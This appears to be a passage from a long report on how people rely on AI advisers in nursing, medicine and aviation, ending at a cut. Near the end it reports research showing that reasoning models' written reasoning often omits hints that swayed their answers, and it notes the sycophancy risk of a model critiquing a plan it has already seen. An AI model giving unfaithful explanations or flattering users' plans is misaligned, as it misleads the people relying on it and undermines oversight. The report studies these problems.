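The largest recent test of wrong predictions in a safety-critical job was in nursing. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. The participants played staff who monitor patients remotely and judge who is about to need emergency care.

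Each participant reviewed ten patient cases. Every case came with a display of the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added to it:

- nothing;
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations that pointed out relevant data;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the rest.

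Accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%. A fall of that size is possible because the score measures how much more worried participants were about emergencies than about other patients, and this gap can become negative. For example, if participants without AI rated their worry at 7 for emergencies and 3 for other patients on average, the gap would be 4 points. A 60% improvement would widen it to 6.4 points. A 120% fall would reduce it to −0.8, meaning that participants worried slightly more about the patients who were fine.

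The annotations had little effect when participants also saw a prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. Rayo said the bar "swept everything else away". Participants went with the prediction even when the annotations pointed to data that contradicted it.

The researchers' own article, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), gives slightly different ranges, with gains of 53% to 67% and losses of 96% to 120%. It adds that the algorithm performed poorly on some cases that participants handled easily on their own. When participants saw the algorithm's misleading predictions for those cases, they got them wrong too, although the two should in theory have compensated for each other's weaknesses.

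Further analysis suggested that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers ruled out laziness and a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the AI. They think the prediction changed how participants read the data.

The results show how much performance can vary, but not how often it would vary that much in a hospital. The researchers wanted to observe people with good, mediocre and poor predictions, so they did not try to match the mix on a working ward. Nearly all the participants were still in training. They also received the prediction with the case, whereas a crew can form its own view before asking a safety oracle.

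### Wrong advice from language models

Some trials with language models come closer to consultation because they let people decide whether to look at the advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations, and the other half had access to a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

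Physicians with the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points in each. Physicians' leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The physicians who consulted it were free to ignore its advice and had 20 hours of training, but neither protected them from flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the harm. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

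A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave all 72 physicians access to recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations contained errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw signals of each recommendation's likely accuracy scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. Some of the physicians without these signals must have accepted errors they were capable of catching.

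Both trials planted errors in half the cases, far more than a crew would tolerate in a real adviser. This makes them useful for testing whether people resist wrong advice, but a poor guide to an adviser's overall effect. If only 1 recommendation in 50 were wrong and each wrong one still caused a 28-point loss, the average loss would be about 0.6 points, which good advice in the other 49 cases could easily outweigh. But the loss per error might grow as errors became rarer, because people would have less reason to stay alert.

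### What makes people rely more

Time pressure and workload increase reliance by making it harder to check the adviser. A crew that is flying the aircraft, talking to a controller and briefing the cabin has little attention left for a second source. Alberdi and colleagues also point out that hurried people may not finish looking for contrary evidence. So a crew may check the adviser least carefully in an emergency, when a mistake would be hardest to undo.

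People also defer more when advice is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A pilot can confirm a runway's length on a chart in seconds, but would need much longer to reproduce an estimate of overrun risk. Risk judgements are therefore the answers crews are most likely to accept unchecked.

Evidence that seems to support the advice strongly affects both overreliance and underreliance. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source CORA cited supported its answer.

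| | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Holding rate | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Physicians who thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. But the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so some physicians may have found the answer convincing first and then read the source generously.

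Fluent wording probably increases reliance too, because people tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge. The evidence for this is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. A direct test would give crews the same wrong advice in confident and in hesitant language.

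A long run of correct answers gives people a good reason to trust the adviser, but it can also lead them to stop checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

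| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. Every participant saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of seeing them first.

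An adviser's good record comes mostly from ordinary cases. If it has been right about 500 routine approaches, the crew has good reason to trust it on routine approaches. The crew knows much less about how it would perform with a brake fault on a wet runway, but may trust its advice there just as much.

### When people reject good advice

The opposite tendency is called algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore make some errors, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

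Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that laypeople gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. Crews are also professionals weighing an adviser against their own judgement, so they resemble the forecasters, who gave the algorithm too little weight.

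Trials with physicians are consistent with this. In the trial of 50 physicians described earlier, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a model barely helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials with better results. In the 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In the 2026 trial, the model improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion. Physicians with the model did not automatically beat the model alone in either trial.

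Such shortfalls can arise because crews reject good advice or because they ask incomplete questions, which can lead to worse advice. The two problems require different remedies, so an airline would need to know which one it had. It could find out by recording the crew's initial plan, the question, the answer and the final decision.

Whether overreliance or underreliance dominates depends partly on how often the adviser is right when it disagrees with the crew. The table compares the worked example with the CORA study. The last row repeats the worked example with a better adviser, which wrongly contradicts the crew only twice.

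| | Advice right, crew wrong | Advice wrong, crew right | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| CORA study | 171 | 48 | 61 | 17 |
| Better adviser, same crew behaviour | 40 | 2 | 10 | 1.2 |

As advisers improve, underreliance will tend to cause a larger share of wrong decisions. With the better adviser, overreliance would do more harm overall only if a case of following wrong advice did more than about eight times as much harm as a case of rejecting right advice.

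Overreliance is the greater danger where wrong advice could be catastrophic and the crew would otherwise have got it right. It is more likely when the crew is rushed, inexperienced or unable to check the advice. Underreliance is more likely among confident experts and crews that have recently seen the adviser fail. Trust in automation typically drops after the first failure and recovers slowly, so one conspicuous mistake about a crosswind could lead a crew to reject sound advice for months.

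The same pilots may make both errors on one flight. They might reject good advice about the landing because they consider landing their own expertise, and accept a wrong fuel calculation because they have no time to repeat it. A general instruction to trust the adviser more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other. Crews would benefit more from learning to tell good advice from bad, which they can do only if the advice comes in a form they can check.

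## Answers, critiques and evidence: the form the advice takes

Miller and Masarie, two physicians who had spent years building diagnostic software, rejected the oracle as a model for it in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990). In this model, the doctor supplies the facts of a case and waits for a verdict. They argued that early developers had chosen too ambitious a role for their programs, and that this was one reason few doctors used them. The objection would apply even to an accurate program, because it concerns what the program leaves for the doctor to do.

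### INTERNIST-1 and QMR

The objection arose from INTERNIST-1, a program that a team at the University of Pittsburgh began developing in the early 1970s. Its medical knowledge came largely through Jack Myers, a physician with a photographic memory whom other leading doctors consulted about their hardest cases.

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program that profiled more than 500 diseases using about 3,550 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Each finding in a disease's profile had an "evoking strength" from 0 to 5, for how strongly it pointed to the disease, and a "frequency" from 1 to 5, for how often patients with the disease had it. Each finding also had an "import" from 1 to 5, for how important it was to explain in any patient.

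The doctor entered the findings, and the program scored every disease that could explain at least one of them. Suppose the disease is alcoholic hepatitis. A patient has Mallory bodies in a liver biopsy (strength 3, worth 20 points), spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin (strength 2, 10 points) and jaundice (strength 1, 4 points). The patient does not have acute diarrhoea, which a substantial minority of sufferers do (frequency 2, minus 4 points). One other finding, of medium importance, does not fit the disease (import 3, minus 10 points). The score is:

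20 + 10 + 4 − 4 − 10 = 20

The program set aside diseases that scored far below the top-scoring one, then worked out which of the rest were rivals to it. Two diseases were rivals if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. The program asked the doctor questions to separate rivals. In an example from *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002), it asked whether the patient had diabetes or a family history of Marfan syndrome to help distinguish a heart attack from a torn aorta.

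On 19 difficult published cases, INTERNIST-1 did about as well as the hospital doctors who had treated the patients but worse than the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Its builders judged it too unreliable for clinical use. The program had no good way to represent how severe a disease was or the order in which symptoms appeared.

INTERNIST-1 was also slow. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Projects* that one case took 60 to 90 minutes of a doctor's time. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary, type it in and watch the program work. The doctor's own judgement went largely unused, although the team came to realise that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard.

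The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), kept the medical knowledge but changed how doctors used it. It ran on a personal computer and offered a set of tools that each took seconds or a few minutes. A doctor could look up which findings best confirmed lupus, or enter a few puzzling findings and see what might connect them. Entering fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count produced a ranked list of 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top.

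QMR could also critique a doctor's proposed diagnosis. It listed the findings that the diagnosis explained, those it predicted but the patient lacked, and those worth checking next. Miller called this the "catalyst" model in a 2002 lecture. He concluded that researchers should test the doctor and the program together, since the aim was for the pair to do better than either alone.

Much of the criticism of INTERNIST-1 concerned the limits of 1970s computers. A modern adviser answers in seconds and can read fuel and weather data without anyone typing them in. The remaining criticism is that the crew only supplies data to an oracle and then receives its answer. A safety oracle can avoid this, but only if its designers choose a form of advice that requires the crew to use its own judgement.

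QMR's history suggests that users may not welcome such a design, because a toolkit takes practice, while anyone can use an oracle at once. At courses run by the American College of Physicians, capable doctors could not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture. They had to sit down with an experienced user and work on problems of their own. QMR is no longer on sale, and Miller suspects that sales faltered because the vendor's training was inadequate.

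### The crew and the adviser as one system

David Woods, later one of the researchers behind the Ohio State nursing experiment, made a similar argument in a 1986 paper, *Cognitive Technologies*. He objected to designs in which the machine is the expert and the person only gathers its data and filters its solutions. He argued that designers should treat person and machine as a single "joint cognitive system" and judge advice by how well the whole system performs.

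In 1987, Woods, Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett reported on technicians who used an expert system to find faults in equipment. Some technicians passively carried out the machine's instructions, while others formed their own ideas about the fault and guided the machine. The active technicians did better, particularly when something happened that the machine's designers had not foreseen.

The adviser's own accuracy score is not enough to decide which design to install. Two advisers could run the same model on the same data, yet crews could make better decisions with one because of how it words its replies.

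### Four answers to one question

Advice can take the form of a recommendation, a critique, evidence or a forecast. Suppose the two diverting pilots are inclined to land at the nearest airport, and they consult the adviser. The table gives a possible reply in each form.

| Form | The adviser's reply | What the crew still has to do | How a bad answer gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Go to the distant airport | Accept or reject it | The crew sees nothing to check it against |
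| Critique of the crew's plan | The runway at the nearest airport is short and wet, and the crosswind is close to the limit | Repair the plan or drop it | The adviser misses a flaw and the crew takes its silence for approval |
| Evidence for and against each option | Nearest: close, with ample fuel, but short, wet and windy. Distant: long and dry, but with less fuel on arrival | Weigh the points and choose | The adviser omits a point, or the crew gives one too much weight |
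| Forecast of consequences | Nearest: 150 metres of runway to spare, or none if braking is poor. Distant: 35 minutes of fuel on landing, or 20 if the storm forces a detour | Think of the options and decide which outcomes are acceptable | The forecast rests on a wrong assumption, or nobody asks about the best option |

The forms differ most when the adviser is wrong. Suppose it assumes the storm will stay clear of the route to the distant airport, but the storm is moving towards that route. The recommendation does not state this assumption. Neither does the critique, because the crew's plan does not involve the distant airport. The crew could spot the assumption in a list of evidence if one entry gave the storm's position and the age of the weather report. With a forecast, the crew can change the assumption themselves and see the fuel figure fall.

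Critiquing can require less knowledge than recommending, as Irandoust (2006) points out in a report for Canada's defence research agency. A program can detect that a crosswind exceeds the aircraft's limit without being able to choose an airport.

Developers once had to build a separate program for each form, but a language model can produce all four from the same data. The review *A roadmap for medical large language models* describes models that summarise a case, point out missing or conflicting information and outline several possible diagnoses in a single conversation. The form therefore depends mostly on what developers instruct the model to do and what the screen displays.

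### A poor route for thirty pilots

The most relevant early experiment, reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994), compared forecasts with recommendations in flight planning. Thirty airline pilots planned routes for four flights that had run into bad weather. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start.

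On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer made a poor suggestion. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might merge. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose particular routes.

| Version | First flight: the computer's route, close to a storm | Second flight: the efficient northern route | Third flight: the poor eastern route |
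|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Suggestions on request | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Suggestion shown at once | 9 | 10 | 4 |

People mostly remember the numbers from the third flight, but these are weak evidence on their own. If the versions made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 1 against 4 would occur about 30% of the time. The results from the first flight are much stronger evidence. All the routes the pilots chose on that flight were reasonable, but most of the pilots who sketched kept further from the storm.

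Layton and colleagues traced this to what the pilots had to look at. A pilot who sketches a route must zoom in on the map to choose each leg. In the first flight, one leg ran close to the predicted storm, and pilots who saw this began to ask what would happen if the prediction was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly viewed it on the national map and thought it looked fine.

The pilots who accepted the poor route were still thinking for themselves. In the group that saw it immediately, nine of the ten worked out at least one quite different route, more than in either of the other groups. Several found the better western route but rejected it solely because of moderate turbulence near its end. They then chose the computer's route without examining it as critically. One pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

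Pilots who sketched also chose poor routes. On the second flight, four of the ten went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took 8 minutes longer. Three of them had never looked at the winds. On the third flight, one pilot went all the way round the storms and burned 24% more fuel than the western route required. Another picked the poor eastern route without any suggestion from the computer. A forecast covers only the options a crew thinks of, so it is little help when those options are poor.

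Layton and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the computer offers the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south. Pilots must compare these routes, which should lead them to look at the weather. The researchers warned that pilots might still fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one. COMBI, which offers up to three airports, follows the same principle.

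Language-model and machine-learning tools have revived the question of what form advice should take. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang, Feger and colleagues studied 32 professional pilots making diversion decisions. They compared recommendations with "continuous support", which helps pilots keep track of their options throughout the flight. Continuous support encouraged pilots to think beyond what the system covered, and pilots who had both kinds of help decided faster. Many of the pilots' comments suggested they wanted quick access to information more than a verdict.

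### A critic in the blood bank

Before a transfusion, laboratory technologists must identify any antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's. They test the patient's blood against a panel of known cells and rule out antibodies one by one, but they can easily rule one out too early.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, built a program that followed technologists' work as they identified antibodies and commented when a step looked wrong. Technologists who used it misdiagnosed significantly fewer of four test cases than those who had no help. Their fuller 1999 paper, *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, reports that the critic eliminated misdiagnoses on the cases it was fully competent to handle. On a case that exceeded its knowledge, users did no worse than people working alone.

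That last result is the main argument for critiquing. The technologist does the whole analysis, so when the critic has nothing useful to contribute, the technologist still has their own answer. But the comparison was with no help, so it does not show that a critique works better than a recommendation. AIDA also commented unasked, as soon as it detected a slip. In a consultation, the crew would have to describe its plan first, and earlier slips might already have shaped that plan.

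A critic can also miss what the crew missed. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans contain a serious flaw, and the critic wrongly objects to 4 of the 80 sound ones. The table shows how far the crew can trust a plan the critic doesn't object to, first if the critic misses 30% of the flaws, and then if it misses 60% because it shares many of the crew's blind spots.

| | Flawed plans it objects to | Flawed plans it passes | Sound plans it passes | Chance that a plan it passes is flawed |
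|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 30% of flaws | 14 | 6 | 76 | 7% |
| Misses 60% of flaws | 8 | 12 | 76 | 14% |

When the weaker critic raises no objection, the chance of a flaw falls only from 20% to 14%, so the crew should not relax. The critic should state what it checked and what it did not, for instance that it checked the runway length and the crosswind but not the fire service, so that the crew does not assume everything was checked and found sound.

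Critiquing also makes sycophancy more likely in a language model, because the model must see the crew's plan. Developers can have the model assess all the options before it sees the crew's choice. They can also instruct it to look for flaws, but then it will find some in every plan, and the crew will need to know which ones are serious. AI Consult, the Kenyan clinicians' system, grades its comments with traffic-light colours for this reason.

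### Evidence on both sides

When an adviser lists evidence for and against each option, the crew has to decide for itself. The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2023 for this design, which he called "evaluative AI". He proposed that the machine should help people test their own hypotheses without recommending an option.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested something similar in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Some read a language model's explanation of why a claim was true or false, and others read search results. The two groups were about equally accurate, and those who read explanations worked faster, but they too readily followed explanations that were wrong. The researchers then had the model argue both for and against each claim. This reduced overreliance, but people who read both arguments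 did no better overall than those who read search results.

A fluent writer can make a weak case look as convincing as a strong one. The reader then loses some of the benefit of the model's judgement when that judgement was right. When the adviser lists points for a crew, they should be facts that differ obviously in size, such as a runway of 1,600 metres against one of 3,000. The adviser should also omit weak points that it would include only for balance.

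### Whether the crew should answer first

One way to protect a crew's judgement is to make the crew commit to a view before it sees the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before they saw its suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion, or press a button to request it, which resembles consulting an adviser. Taken together, these obstacles reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

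A larger study with newer AI found the same effect of order. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu and colleagues had 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

Good evidence also supports the opposite order. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* draws on an experiment in which 260 family doctors diagnosed fictitious patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. Some doctors received a list of possible diagnoses early in the consultation, and others received suggestions late. Olga Kostopoulou and colleagues, who first reported the experiment in 2015, found that early suggestions made doctors more accurate than no suggestions, while late ones made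 no clear difference.

A likely reason is that by the end of a consultation the doctor has settled on an answer and gathered facts to suit it. *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system* observed this in a clinic using software for patients with new chest pain. In two-thirds of cases, clinicians consulted the software only after they had told the patient their decision and the patient had left the room. They disagreed with its advice on tests in almost half the observed cases, and kept to their own decision every time.

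The two sets of results are consistent if early advice has two effects. A list of possibilities can lead a doctor to consider something they would never have thought of, while a single wrong verdict can mislead them on a case they would have got right. A crew can get most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm by asking early and stating a provisional view with the question. In the diversion, the captain might say that the nearest airport looks best and that the crosswind is the main worry. This takes about ten seconds and does not commit the crew to that airport. The adviser could then add options and hazards the captain has not mentioned, and give its own preference last.

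### Saying how sure it is

An adviser can also tell the crew when to doubt it. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), in which 404 people answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When its answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more of the questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. Some people still followed wrong answers that came with a warning. The participants were members of the public, so crews may react differently. However, accuracy signals also helped the physicians in the 2026 trial of behavioural nudges.

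An adviser's expressions of doubt help only if they are calibrated, so that they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose an adviser gives 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and expresses doubt about 20, including 7 of the wrong ones. A crew that checks only the doubtful answers makes 20 checks and finds 7 of the 10 errors. If the adviser adds the same warning to all 100, the crew must check everything or learn to ignore the warning.

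*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when they made it no easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect its actual confidence.

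The adviser should also give the reason for its doubt, such as an old braking report, so that the crew knows what to check.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, could explain its reasoning. Its builders thought this would make it more acceptable, but *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* records that clinicians never used it routinely. Many people, including developers, still expect explanations to solve the problem, because a crew that sees the reasoning can judge whether it is sound.

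Explanations can make people follow advice without making them better at judging it. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, explanations from a language model made lay participants more accurate when the AI was right, but reduced their accuracy by more when the AI was wrong. Experienced physicians benefited in both cases, presumably because they could compare the explanation with what they knew, while lay people could judge only whether it sounded plausible. Even a trained crew may resemble the lay participants on subjects outside its expertise. Pilots, for example, know a lot about crosswinds but may know little about the statistics behind an estimate of overrun risk.

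Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues showed this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. When checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze, the explanation helped little. An adviser's explanation should therefore point to a specific fact that the crew can confirm, such as the time and source of a wind report.

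A language model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. Newer models have replaced both, but if a captain's leading question swayed the adviser, its explanation might still cite only the runway and the weather. The crew should check the claims in the explanation and not assume that it records how the adviser reached its view.

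Supporting details also help little when a recommendation dominates the screen, as happened with the annotations in the Ohio State experiment. Designers who want the crew to read the evidence should show it before the recommendation or make the recommendation less prominent.

### Emergencies and planning

Each of these remedies adds work. A crew that states its own view, reads evidence for three airports and checks two facts might spend three minutes on a question that a recommendation would settle in ten seconds. The extra time is worthwhile if the aircraft has 40 minutes of spare fuel, but if it has five, the delay may be more dangerous than an occasional wrong recommendation.

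In an emergency that leaves only a few minutes, a recommendation is usually the best form, because comparing options takes attention that the crew needs for flying. The adviser should give one reason and the fact that would most easily change its advice. In the diversion, it might recommend the distant airport, cite the wet runway at the nearest one, and add that the advice holds only if the storm stays west of the route. The pilots can check the storm on their own radar while they turn. The adviser should also name the second-best airport, in case the crew knows a reason to rule out the first.

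Pilots can do some of the slower work before an emergency. During a quiet cruise, they can use forecasts to see which airports they could reach from each part of the route and how much fuel they would have on landing. If an engine then fails, they already know the main options and can compare a recommendation with them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the pilots who had both kinds of help decided faster, which suggests that this could work.

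When crews are planning, they have time to ask for more than a direct answer. A ship's officer preparing to enter a narrow channel can draw up a passage plan, ask the adviser for a critique and then use forecasts to test what would happen if the tide turned early. Surgical teams can do the same the day before an operation. Because the team drafts the plan before consulting the adviser, it has already done its own thinking, and it can still change the plan easily if the adviser objects.

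Crews dislike extra steps and will probably abandon them if every question requires them. An airline could reserve them for decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse, such as committing to an airport without enough fuel to go elsewhere. A simple factual question, such as the length of a runway, needs only an answer.

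## What trials in clinics, cockpits and ships have found

The best-tested system close to a safety oracle is AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer. These officers have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, and they usually work without a senior colleague nearby. AI Consult uses a language model to check the officer's notes during the visit. Like crews in safety-critical operations, the officers must decide quickly and some of their mistakes can be fatal, although they work alone rather than as a crew.

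### A version that officers had to ask

Officers consulted Penda's first version, introduced in February 2024, by clicking a button and choosing which part of the visit they wanted feedback on. The model then gave comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model, ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

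Penda's own staff checked 100 cases from this version and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger review of the first version, which Penda was still using from July to September 2024. Physicians examined 1,469 records from those months and found harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the officer's final notes. In 118 other cases, risks in the officer's first draft were absent from the final one.

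If 7.8% of records contained harmful advice, a random sample of 100 would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of including none. The physicians therefore probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's staff. They also judged that the advice followed local guidelines in all but 14 records, so they judged at least 101 of the 115 records with harmful advice to be consistent with the guidelines.

### How the current version works

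In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with automatic checks. Whenever an officer finishes one of the main fields in the record, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medication, software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

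| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

The officer can keep the original plan in every case.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which Vyonne Njeri, one of the officers, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow message prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds about half the recommendations helpful and says the rest are seldom wrong.

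Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also relaxed the threshold for red alerts about missing medical history because there were too many. The green tick was useful because, without it, officers waited to see whether a warning was coming.

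AI Consult now interrupts officers as well as advising them. With the yellow bell, officers can still choose whether to read the advice, but they no longer decide when to seek it. The two large studies of this version therefore test alerts combined with optional advice, rather than consultation alone.

### The 2025 study of errors

Penda gave AI Consult to about half its clinical officers, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits from 30 January to 18 April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

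The main results cover visits from 1 March. The table gives the published reductions in errors and the approximate error rates that they imply.

| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

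More than half the visits without the tool had a treatment error, but the definition was broad and included a missing follow-up plan as well as the wrong medicine. When two of the physicians rated the same treatment, their scores were within one point of each other only 67% of the time.

Random disagreement of this kind would not favour either group, but differences in the notes could. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, partly because the tool prompted them for missing details. A physician who reads only the notes may rate a better-described visit higher, even if the care was the same. Officers with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it.

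### What encouragement changed

AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 4% in February, its first month, a change that could have been due to chance. The reduction was 13% from March onward.

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For officers without the tool, the software ran the same checks but hid the results. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. In March, Penda began actively encouraging officers to use the advice. Respected colleagues coached them and discussed cases in which a warning had improved care, and managers showed each officer how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

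Encouragement probably helped, but Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its thresholds during the first month, and the study can't separate these effects. Unresolved warnings are an imperfect target, because an officer can sometimes clear one by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the patient's care.

Officers with AI Consult also triggered fewer warnings. The share of their visits in which the initial check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%.

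### Serious harms

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose officers had AI Consult and five about other patients. Reviewers found no case in which its advice had caused harm. In three of the seven, AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer course, for example when an officer prescribed an unsuitable drug to a patient in early pregnancy.

The reports included one death in each group. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The hidden checks had produced several red warnings that the officer could not see. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had recommended oxygen, but red warnings did not appear reliably at that early stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

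Both deaths might have been preventable, but two cases are too few to show that the tool saves lives. Safety reports also depend on someone noticing a problem, so harm from advice that looked reasonable to everyone involved can go unreported.

### The randomised trial

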